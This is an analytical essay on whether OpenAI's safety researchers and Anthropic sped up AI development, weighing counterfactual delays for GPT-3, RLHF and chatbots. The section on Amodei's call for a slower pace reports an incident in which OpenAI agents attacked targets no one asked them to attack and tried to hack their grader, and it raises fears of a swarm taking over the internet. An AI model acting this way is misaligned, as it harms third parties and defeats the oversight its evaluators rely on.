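Meena, a chatbot, is the best evidence that the delay would have been short. Google trained it before OpenAI published either the scaling laws or GPT-3, although GPT-2 was already public. The chips that trained Meena, running at the same speed, could have done all the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about 84 days. A real run would have taken longer, because a 175-billion-parameter model is harder to divide among chips than a small one. Still, Google had enough hardware to train GPT-3 in months rather than years. Hao's remark that a few dozen chips counted as large-scale was true of universities but not of Google.

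However, Google used its chips differently. Meena had only about a seventieth as many parameters as GPT-3. GShard, a translation model, and Switch Transformer had far more than GPT-3, but each word passed through a tiny fraction of the network, which kept computation low. Google had the computing power and knew how to build enormous networks, but it had not yet combined them in one dense language model. The computing power it used to train each model was not climbing steadily toward GPT-3's level either. Google trained Switch Transformer five months after OpenAI published GPT-3, using less computing power than it had for Meena.

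David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models for a year. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 interview, he recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer at Google, had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan thought OpenAI was probably duplicating Shazeer's work and that Google would finish first.

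After moving to Google, Luan learned why it hadn't. Researchers there used credits to bid for chips, and anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He said that if Google had given Shazeer half its AI chips, "they would have destroyed us."

His account is consistent with either a short delay or a long one. A senior executive could have removed the obstacle with a single decision, perhaps within months. But Google had organised its research around small groups choosing their own projects, and without GPT-3 it would have lacked the strongest argument for changing that. Luan was also speaking years later, and he had reason to credit his old team's success to its focus. Still, his fear of Google suggests that at least one senior person at OpenAI did not expect a long lead.

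Few other companies could have gone first. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale." According to Tag1, a consulting firm, Scott had tried and failed to reproduce Google's and OpenAI's work on language. Yet in February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-2 and a tenth as many as GPT-3. By then Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so it was not a fully independent rival.

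### After GPT-3 became public

Once OpenAI had published GPT-3, other companies began to announce models of similar size.

| Model and developer | Date | Connection with OpenAI's work |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google | Announced May 2021 | Grew out of Meena, but followed GPT-3 |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver; Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | May and August 2021 | Followed GPT-3's example |
| Gopher, DeepMind | Trained late 2020, announced December 2021 | Scaling work began before GPT-3's release, after Irving arrived from OpenAI |
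| Chinchilla, DeepMind | March 2022 | Revised OpenAI's advice on model size and data |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | Followed GPT-3, with an older Google interest in scale |
| OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | Deliberate reproduction of GPT-3 |

All the teams on this list were working after GPT-3 appeared, so their projects don't show whether they would have scaled language models without it. Before May 2020, a manager who approved such a project risked millions of dollars on a model that might turn out no more useful than a small one. Afterwards, managers knew that such a project had succeeded once. The GPT-3 paper also described the model's design and much of its training data. AI21 Labs presented a similar model fifteen months later, which shows how fast a company could follow OpenAI but not whether it could have gone first.

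Publication might also have discouraged some rivals. A team that wants to be first has less reason to continue once another team succeeds, and a company that can pay for access to GPT-3 has less need to build its own model. The list could therefore be missing a model that Google might have trained in 2020 if OpenAI hadn't trained one first.

Companies that were slow to follow GPT-3 are better evidence of what would have happened without it than companies that followed quickly. If a company took two years after seeing that GPT-3 worked, it would probably have taken at least as long without seeing it. Meta's delay came mostly before it decided to do the work. It started training OPT-175B about a year and a half after GPT-3 came out, and then needed less than three months. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post written soon after GPT-3's release, predicted projects a hundred times larger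 at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. But PaLM, nearly two years later, used only about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3.

DeepMind looks like the quickest follower. It trained Gopher about six months after GPT-3 became public, then waited a year to announce it. Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team for RLHF, joined DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, Irving brought a memo arguing for larger language models. Irving has since said that colleagues began scaling up soon after he arrived, partly to use the models for alignment research, and that GPT-3 gave the project an institutional push. DeepMind might therefore have trained something like Gopher without GPT-3. But its work is poor evidence of what would have happened if safety researchers everywhere had refused to scale, because Irving, a safety researcher himself, helped start it.

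### Hao's case for a long delay

In *Empire of AI*, Hao argues that other companies and investors, even those in Silicon Valley, did not invest heavily in scaling until after ChatGPT. She attributes OpenAI's path to its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. She writes that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, responded to GPT-3 by urging his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. At Meta, she writes, researchers who wanted to build large language models could not interest their leaders and had to scrape together chips themselves.

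The evidence supports Hao on priorities better than on whether rivals would train large models. Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Its leaders may well have refused to reorganise the company around language models, but they let researchers train one three times the size of GPT-3. Luan's story also fits Hao's description of Google as badly organised for large projects, though Shazeer's ambitions are evidence that someone there was thinking on this scale.

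Hao makes a similar argument about China. A Chinese AI researcher told her in 2023 that no team in the country could have obtained $1 billion, let alone $10 billion, for a technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. This is plausible for the years of spending that led from GPT-3 to today's models, but GPT-3 itself cost much less. *Are we in an AI overhang?* cites an estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's computing power and describes that as insignificant for a very large company.

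Chinese companies trained models of GPT-3's size before ChatGPT was released. Huawei announced PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters, in April 2021, and Baidu announced the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan that December. Both came after GPT-3, so they are consistent with the claim that China would not have gone first. But they show that money for a model of this size was available in China once somebody had demonstrated the idea.

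Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, reveals little about what rivals were planning. It concerned OpenAI's change from a non-profit laboratory to a commercial business, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. Two months later he said that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance and had ended up speeding up the race (*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, The News International, 2026). He cited Anthropic's split from OpenAI and its later success as evidence, which is relevant to how competition grew but does not show what Google would have trained in 2020.

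### OpenAI without its safety researchers

If Amodei and his colleagues had declined to work on GPT-3, another team at OpenAI might have done it, because others there had their own reasons to continue. Hao writes that Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling transformers, that Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile and that Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Luan recalls Sutskever constantly telling colleagues that data centres would one day cover the world.

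Others would probably have built a smaller model first, since Amodei was the one who insisted on using all of Microsoft's chips at once. An intermediate model might have delayed OpenAI by several months to a year, and it would have tested whether the trend continued before anyone paid for a much larger run.

If the safety researchers had held back from 2018 onward, OpenAI might not have had those chips at all. Amodei's group had helped to scale up GPT-2, and OpenAI used a slightly larger version to win over Microsoft. At the last meeting before Microsoft invested, Luan demonstrated the model, which was only a day or two old, and let Nadella and Scott type in whatever they liked. Hao reports that Gates, who had been unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing and robotics work, changed his mind after a GPT-2 demonstration in April 2019. Radford might have produced a good enough model without the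 safety team, but OpenAI could have lost the investment that paid for GPT-3 if the demonstration had been weaker.

### The range of delay

Without OpenAI's work, the scaling laws could have arrived anywhere from zero to about two years later. The basic discovery would not have been delayed, since other groups had already published power laws for data and model size. The longer estimate applies to OpenAI's law for computing power and its advice on how to spend a computing budget. DeepMind published its revision 26 months after the original, but it built on OpenAI's work, so we can't tell from its date when an independent version would have appeared. A much longer delay is unlikely, though, because anyone about to spend millions of dollars on one model has good reason to run cheap experiments first.

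Without the safety researchers, a model comparable to GPT-3 would probably have appeared between six months and three years later than GPT-3 did. The delay might have been only six months if their colleagues at OpenAI had gone ahead more gradually, or if somebody at Google had given Shazeer the chips. It might have been three years if Google had been the next to try, since PaLM came 23 months after GPT-3 and Google could easily have taken another year without GPT-3's example.

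Falling costs make a delay of much more than three years hard to believe. By Clark's figures, the price of training GPT-2 fell by nearly two-thirds a year. At that rate, GPT-3's $5 million training run in 2020 would have cost about $200,000 in 2023. Prices would have fallen more slowly without GPT-3, because it encouraged some of the research and investment that lowered them. But even at $1 million, many start-ups could have afforded to try a run of that size.

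Estimates of how much later others would have developed RLHF depend on which step they would have had to take. Academic groups were already training simpler programs on human preferences, and one of them might have moved to modern neural networks a year or two after 2017. Applying the method to language models could have taken much longer, because few people had a commercial reason to try before GPT-3. Christiano wrote that RLHF became more important over time but that it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it."

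Other laboratories' work before ChatGPT gives him only limited support. Habryka was wrong that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with an RLHF system, since DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but Irving helped to lead that project too. Google's LaMDA team, which had weaker links to OpenAI, had people rate its chatbot's replies and used the ratings for supervised fine-tuning and for filtering out bad answers, but did not use reinforcement learning. Meta released a chatbot trained with RLHF in July 2023, sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper made the method public. A company that had to work out the method for itself might have put RLHF into a product six months to two years after OpenAI did.

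## How do Anthropic's founders judge their company's effect?

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public until early 2023. Both the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have cited this as an example of choosing caution over speed. But in November 2026 Amodei wrote that his strategy for making AI safer works best when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading makes the whole field move faster.

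### The trade-off in 2023

The founders' first argument for a new company was about how to build AI rather than how fast to build it. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his group left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because it thought the leadership wasn't taking safety seriously enough.

In its *Core views* essay of March 2023, Anthropic wrote that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that if such systems were very dangerous, researchers would need large models to prove it. But a company that builds large models may bring the danger closer. Anthropic said it must make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

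Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to plan for a fast one. To avoid speeding up progress, it left most of its capabilities research unpublished and tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities.

Anthropic still withholds information for this reason. In the autumn of 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy also protects a company's lead, so it isn't clear evidence of restraint.

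The rule had a gap from the start, because Anthropic published safety methods, and some of them also speed up AI development. In *Core views*, Anthropic predicted that AI systems would help build better ones, and it thought this had already begun. One of its two examples was Constitutional AI, its own safety method, which reduces the need for human feedback.

### The first Claude

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began to release the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

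Two years later, Amodei told CFR that the delay had lasted about six months. He said the company was unsure how safe the model was and whether "we wanted to be the ones to kind of kick off a race." He thought Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences."

These accounts are compatible. Anthropic did not mention a race when it explained the delay in 2023, but a model barely better than those already on sale gives rivals little new to match. Six months is less than the time between spring 2022 and the release, so Amodei was probably counting from when Claude was ready for the public.

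Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude can't have held back the race for long, because OpenAI started the race in November 2022. If Claude was ready that August, the delay postponed the race by three months, and waiting after November came too late to prevent it. If the race made AI progress 10 percent faster, three months without it would delay powerful AI by a little over a week.

Amodei does not discuss one consequence of his explanation. If one company could start a race by releasing a chatbot, a single launch can change the pace of the whole field. Habryka said the same about ChatGPT. Anthropic's later releases could also have changed the pace, though probably by less once the race was under way.

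### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei's main argument that Anthropic does more good than harm is what he calls the race to the top. His fullest description of it is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic publishes a safety method, and other companies adopt it. Anthropic also adopts a responsible practice, and people who care about it come to work there. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in the practice because they want to hire such people too. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry.

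He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He claims that if Anthropic acts this way, AI will be less dangerous overall than if the company didn't exist.

Amodei's main example of the first step, the copying of published methods, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He told CFR that Anthropic paid for this work for about four years, although it had no commercial value, and published all of it. This is good evidence that the company spent money on something that could benefit everyone, but he did not say which rivals had used the research or whether it had made their models safer.

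His better example of a practice that spread was the responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first company to issue one, and he said the other companies had all followed within a few months. One of the founders says in *Building Anthropic* that other laboratories also "almost immediately" cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models.

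Anthropic going first doesn't prove that it caused other companies to follow, because they may have been responding to governments or to their own staff. To establish the cause, someone inside a rival company would have to explain why it acted. Companies can also copy a weaker version of a practice as easily as a stronger one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI points out that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop, even if other companies don't, when it can't give assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

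The evidence about recruits is Amodei's own recollection. He writes that once a few of them have given their reasons, rival companies become much more interested "almost without fail." He doesn't name a company, and he calls the practice only "X." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but suspects that some candidates praise X to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to the people they want to hire.

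The clearest case of a rival responding came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Amodei with a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). But OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to accept more scrutiny, because its AI agents had recently attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face.

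Amodei also told CFR that the years since the founders left had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. In an experiment, though, the treatment of one group shouldn't affect the other. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and staff, and Amodei himself argues that each changes what the other does. So even if comparing them shows which behaved better, it can't show how OpenAI would have behaved, or how fast it would have moved, without Anthropic.

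Competition spreads capabilities as well as safety practices. A rival that wants to match Anthropic's evaluators will also want to match its best model. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He thinks the higher standards don't justify the acceleration, because even Anthropic's are far too low to protect people from the danger. Amodei believes that careful engineering can make the risk very small, and someone who shares that belief could accept a good deal of acceleration in exchange for higher standards.

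### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Apart from raising standards, Anthropic wants to be at the frontier so that democracies develop powerful AI before authoritarian states do. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic hoped that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a close race with China's government. Someone who accepts this argument may think it good that Anthropic speeds up American AI.

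In January 2026 Amodei still argued that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on. In June he wrote that the measures Anthropic and others had been promoting, such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports, were "not enough," though they had seemed to be all that was possible.

By September he wanted AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons:

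1. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
2. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

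Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Under the proposal, companies would continue training models and progress would "still seem fast," but they would take time to make each model safe. Amodei did not think he should have asked for this sooner, because he thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

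Amodei's essay is less useful as a judgment of Anthropic's own effect. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development across the industry, "including at Anthropic," but he did not ask how much of this was due to Anthropic. He said the company had tried to put caution ahead of speed.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, note that Amodei published his call for a slowdown during METR's assessment. METR's figure describes Anthropic's own progress, not its influence on others, but it is still hard to reconcile with putting caution ahead of speed, unless rivals would have set the same pace without Anthropic.

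Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, judged the company more harshly. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the initial training of models, and resigned on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared. In the resignation post, which Mok (2026) reproduces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Coxon criticized the companies' conduct in the post but didn't estimate how much either had sped up AI.

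### An admission without a number

In October, Calvin published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei replied on X with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was to hold back the powerful Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it let a few partners use them for defensive security work. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

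In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the nine decisions came at substantial cost, though he suspects that circumstances forced some of them. But a decision's cost to Anthropic is a poor measure of how much it slows AI. When Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies or blocks requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, it loses revenue and may prevent harm without changing the pace of research. Even the Mythos delay may have done little to slow research, because a company can withhold a model from customers while using it to build the next one.

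Four of Calvin's complaints were more directly about speed: Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, the share of AI development tasks that Claude now leads, and its heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call for a slowdown. He took responsibility for three other items, about the company's public statements and a draft law, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better.

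At the end of November, Amodei wrote that there is "a real tension" because the leading company can do more to get others to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He said Anthropic had surely handled it imperfectly and made many mistakes, but he thought its record "validates the overall strategy."

This is a much clearer admission than the one in *Core views*. In 2023 Anthropic was trying not to speed AI up, and it released Claude only when others had nearly caught up. Now Amodei accepts some acceleration in exchange for influence. But he doesn't say how much, and without at least a rough figure nobody can check whether the influence was worth it. If Anthropic made the whole field 1 percent faster from early 2021 to November 2026, it brought powerful AI forward by about three weeks, or by about seven months if it made the field 10 percent faster. Amodei wrote in September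 that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, losing three weeks matters little, but losing seven months would be serious.

He also leaves open how far ahead Anthropic needs to be. In October he wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company running it is at the frontier, but in a footnote to the November essay he wrote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If a close second place preserved most of the influence, Anthropic could have had that influence while accelerating AI less.

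Anthropic has said that if one laboratory paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But if being ahead accelerates the field, stepping back should slow it at least a little. Anthropic can hold this view of pauses and also believe that being ahead accelerates the field only if it thinks the slowdown would be too small to make up for the lost influence.

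Along with the November essay, Anthropic announced two voluntary steps that do affect its speed. It will try waiting 14 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and it will delay the initial training of one model by six weeks while other research continues. Amodei suggests the law should require every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effects of these steps using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this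 is a slight underestimate. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. If both guesses are about right, Anthropic's six-week delay would roughly cancel out that effect.

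## Did Anthropic intensify the AI race?

Critics had accused Anthropic of accelerating AI long before Amodei wrote that being ahead has this effect. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run research programmes for newcomers to AI safety, made the most detailed case in September 2025. Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists." The label confused some readers because an accelerationist is usually somebody who wants technology to advance faster, whereas Ellen was describing what the founders did, whatever they wanted.

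Ellen attributes most of the harm to two decisions by Anthropic's founders. They scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 while at OpenAI, and then started a company that competed with OpenAI on capabilities. Ellen thinks each decision brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing the founders did afterwards could make up for it.

### Ellen's history

Ellen's account of the OpenAI years relies heavily on Karen Hao's reporting that Amodei insisted on a very large jump to GPT-3 when colleagues suggested smaller steps. Ellen asks what would have happened if the safety researchers had refused to continue after seeing GPT-1, and compares them unfavourably with Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models.

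Some of the details are wrong. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, not December, and it sold access to the model before Microsoft had any part in selling it. Ellen's claim that no other company was prepared to train language models on this scale is also wrong, and unlike the other errors, it affects the argument. Google already had enough chips by the end of 2019, and mainly had yet to decide to use them for one very large model. Ellen acknowledges that the essay makes GPT look like the work of safety researchers alone, although Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling.

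The Anthropic founders' own research on scaling laws gave them a reason to start the company quickly. In a passage Ellen quotes from Hao's book, a person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the laws meant frontier models would keep getting more expensive to train, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock."

Ellen also sees a pattern of people in the safety community backing a new company because they had lost faith in an older one. DeepMind's founders raised early money with help from people worried about AI. Altman and Musk distrusted DeepMind after Google bought it, so they started OpenAI. The Amodeis distrusted OpenAI, so they started Anthropic. The older companies carried on each time, which left three companies competing where there might have been one.

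That is a good reason to be suspicious of the next safety-minded start-up, but it doesn't show how much the third company sped up the field. If the founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the people who knew most about scaling and might have moved faster. Their departure could have sped up the whole field only if the new company attracted money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, or made its rivals hurry.

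An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to Ellen that the essay was "one-sided and uncharitable" and that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee did not consider Hao a reliable source on Anthropic, and said they would have resigned and spoken out years ago if they agreed with Ellen. Their view carries some weight because they had seen a lot that outsiders had not. But they said they had no time for a detailed response and did not list the errors, and their time at Anthropic gave them no direct view of the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Ellen had said at the start that the essay was not a balanced analysis.

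### The two weeks before ChatGPT

The best evidence that Anthropic made a rival hurry concerns a chatbot that Anthropic was deliberately not releasing. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant," and John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. After hearing the rumours, Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. One person recalled that staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks." OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

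Reuters attributes the story to four unnamed people, and Schulman did not respond to its request for comment. But the account is specific, giving both a cause for the rush and an alternative date.

Anthropic's defenders have usually cited this period in its favour. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that contrasted ChatGPT's launch with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back until another company had released something similar. She thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have provoked. The reporting doesn't contradict her about Anthropic's intentions, but it suggests that holding Claude back was not enough, because Anthropic couldn't control what its competitors heard about the chatbot.

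If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, the rumours brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. If the race that followed made AI progress 10 percent faster, the early start would bring powerful AI forward by about ten days. This estimate may be too high, since OpenAI had only considered waiting until March and might have launched sooner for another reason. If the first public chatbot had run on GPT-4, it would also have been much more impressive than ChatGPT, so a later launch might have set off a more intense race.

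If the four sources are right, Anthropic's existence started the race sooner, though the company did not intend this or release anything to cause it. Of the four episodes critics cite most often, this is the only one in which people at a rival company describe speeding up because of Anthropic.

### The billion-dollar plan

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic presentation for investors. The company wanted to build a model, tentatively called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. It expected to spend a billion dollars over the next 18 months. It also predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up."

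Only a month earlier, Anthropic had promised in *Core views* to make every effort to keep its safety research from speeding up dangerous technology. Ellen and others took the presentation as evidence that the company was telling safety supporters one thing and investors another.

Claude-Next would have needed about four times as much computation as Google's PaLM, a normal step for a company trying to keep up with the leaders. TechCrunch reported that it would need about 10^25 arithmetic operations, but overstated this as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models. GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23, and PaLM, announced a year before the report, had used roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

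Anthropic's defenders gave several explanations for its boast about being too far ahead to catch. One thought that start-ups routinely exaggerate to investors, and that Anthropic might be drawing money away from more dangerous companies. The writer Gwern thought the presentation could be consistent with a promise of restraint, because Anthropic might build an excellent model and keep it in reserve, so that new competitors would know they could never catch up, while still letting OpenAI release the best public model. A critic answered that investors were unlikely to give billions to a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main rival. The critic's reading is more natural, since the "anyone" who could not catch up presumably includes OpenAI.

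The presentation is good evidence that Anthropic meant to compete at the frontier, but it doesn't show that the plan sped up the race. To tell, we would need to know where the money would have gone otherwise, or whether OpenAI or Google changed its plans after reading about Claude-Next.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, believed after talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." Gwern had a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but would release only the second-best and wait for somebody else to move first. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former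 executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same understanding.

Amodei was vaguer in public. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said Anthropic shouldn't build models "way bigger" than other organisations' or try to stir up excitement about them. He wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art" for safety research. He didn't say that Anthropic would never go ahead of the others, though a listener could easily conclude that it would stay slightly behind.

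In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. Whether Opus advanced the frontier depends on the comparison. Anthropic's main table compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, had done better than Opus on every test for which both had published results, and Anthropic acknowledged its higher reported scores in a footnote. But later that month, Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Willison (2024) pointed out that the best available model was now from a company other than OpenAI for the first time, and that everyone else had taken a year to catch up.

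Anthropic employees told one critic that staying behind had been more like a priority at the time than an explicit policy. In the discussion below *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an employee who had followed the company since its founding called the affair "an honest miscommunication" that had grown as people repeated it. A critic offered to bet that this was wrong. When somebody asked in 2024, Anthropic reportedly said it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

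Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei may have explained himself badly. He may have meant what they heard and changed his mind after ChatGPT. He may also have chosen words to reassure them without committing himself, or he may have deceived them or himself. Two people who spoke to him got much the same impression, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. But even the critics who feel misled concede that the promise was never a firm public commitment, and nobody has shown what Amodei said. The record supports the claim that Anthropic let important supporters believe it would restrain itself, and later did not consider itself bound to do so, but it doesn't establish that Amodei lied.

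In October 2025, Moskovitz said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* that he was an observer on Anthropic's board. He called the question of whether safety work also creates dangerous capabilities a "super real tension" and said he did not feel he had resolved it. He also said researchers would now describe the release of GPT-2 as dangerous because "it accelerated the race, it was the starting gun." OpenAI's published warnings in 2019 were about misuse, so this is a later judgment on the earlier work of Anthropic's founders, not a record of what they feared then.

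### Did Claude 3 speed anyone up?

A company can break a promise about the pace of AI development without affecting that pace. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that releasing Opus may even have slowed OpenAI down. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors would expect it to charge high prices and would give it a lot of money. If several companies had comparable models, nobody would know which would win, so investors would split the same money between them and each company could expect lower profits.

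The argument works only if total investment stays fixed. Suppose investors would have given OpenAI $30 billion. If two equal rivals appear and investors still have $30 billion, each company gets $10 billion. But if competition leads cloud companies and other investors to put in $90 billion, OpenAI still gets $30 billion and has two well-funded rivals. Amazon alone had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the time Ellen wrote. Another defender of the company admitted that most of Anthropic's money would probably not have gone to OpenAI, and guessed that it would have gone to other start-ups or to Google's own research. A commenter asked whether the argument implied that competition leads to worse products.

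The critics have no direct evidence that Claude 3 Opus sped up the race either, so that claim is unproved. One critic imagined an OpenAI manager writing to staff that they should release their best models a bit faster from now on. This is plausible, but nobody has produced such a message. In a poll on the forum where much of this argument took place, most respondents did not think that deploying Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. Ellen, too, concedes that none of Anthropic's releases up to October 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art, and that one could argue the company had kept its original commitment.

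The evidence about later products is better. Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, found that OpenAI moved more resources into its coding tool, Codex, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. Anthropic had also responded to OpenAI around the end of 2024, when Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's success with them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind Chatbot Arena, told Reuters that when either company releases something, people now expect the other to follow with a release of its own.

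Moving staff from one product to another doesn't necessarily speed up the whole field. Moving them to coding tools may be an exception, since AI companies use those tools to build the next models. If OpenAI worked harder on AI that writes software because of Anthropic's success, that may have sped up research at both companies more than a better chatbot would have.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed in writing to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, calls this the policy's only real brake. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 without that commitment. The new version has "Frontier Safety Roadmaps," sets of goals that the company will publish and then grade itself on.

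Ellen had warned five months earlier that Anthropic could change its internal policies whenever it liked and that nobody could trust its board to stop it. Amodei's answer, that the company needed flexibility, is easiest to defend if rivals would not have paused too, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might carry on, and the promise was valuable to outsiders because it didn't depend on what those rivals did.

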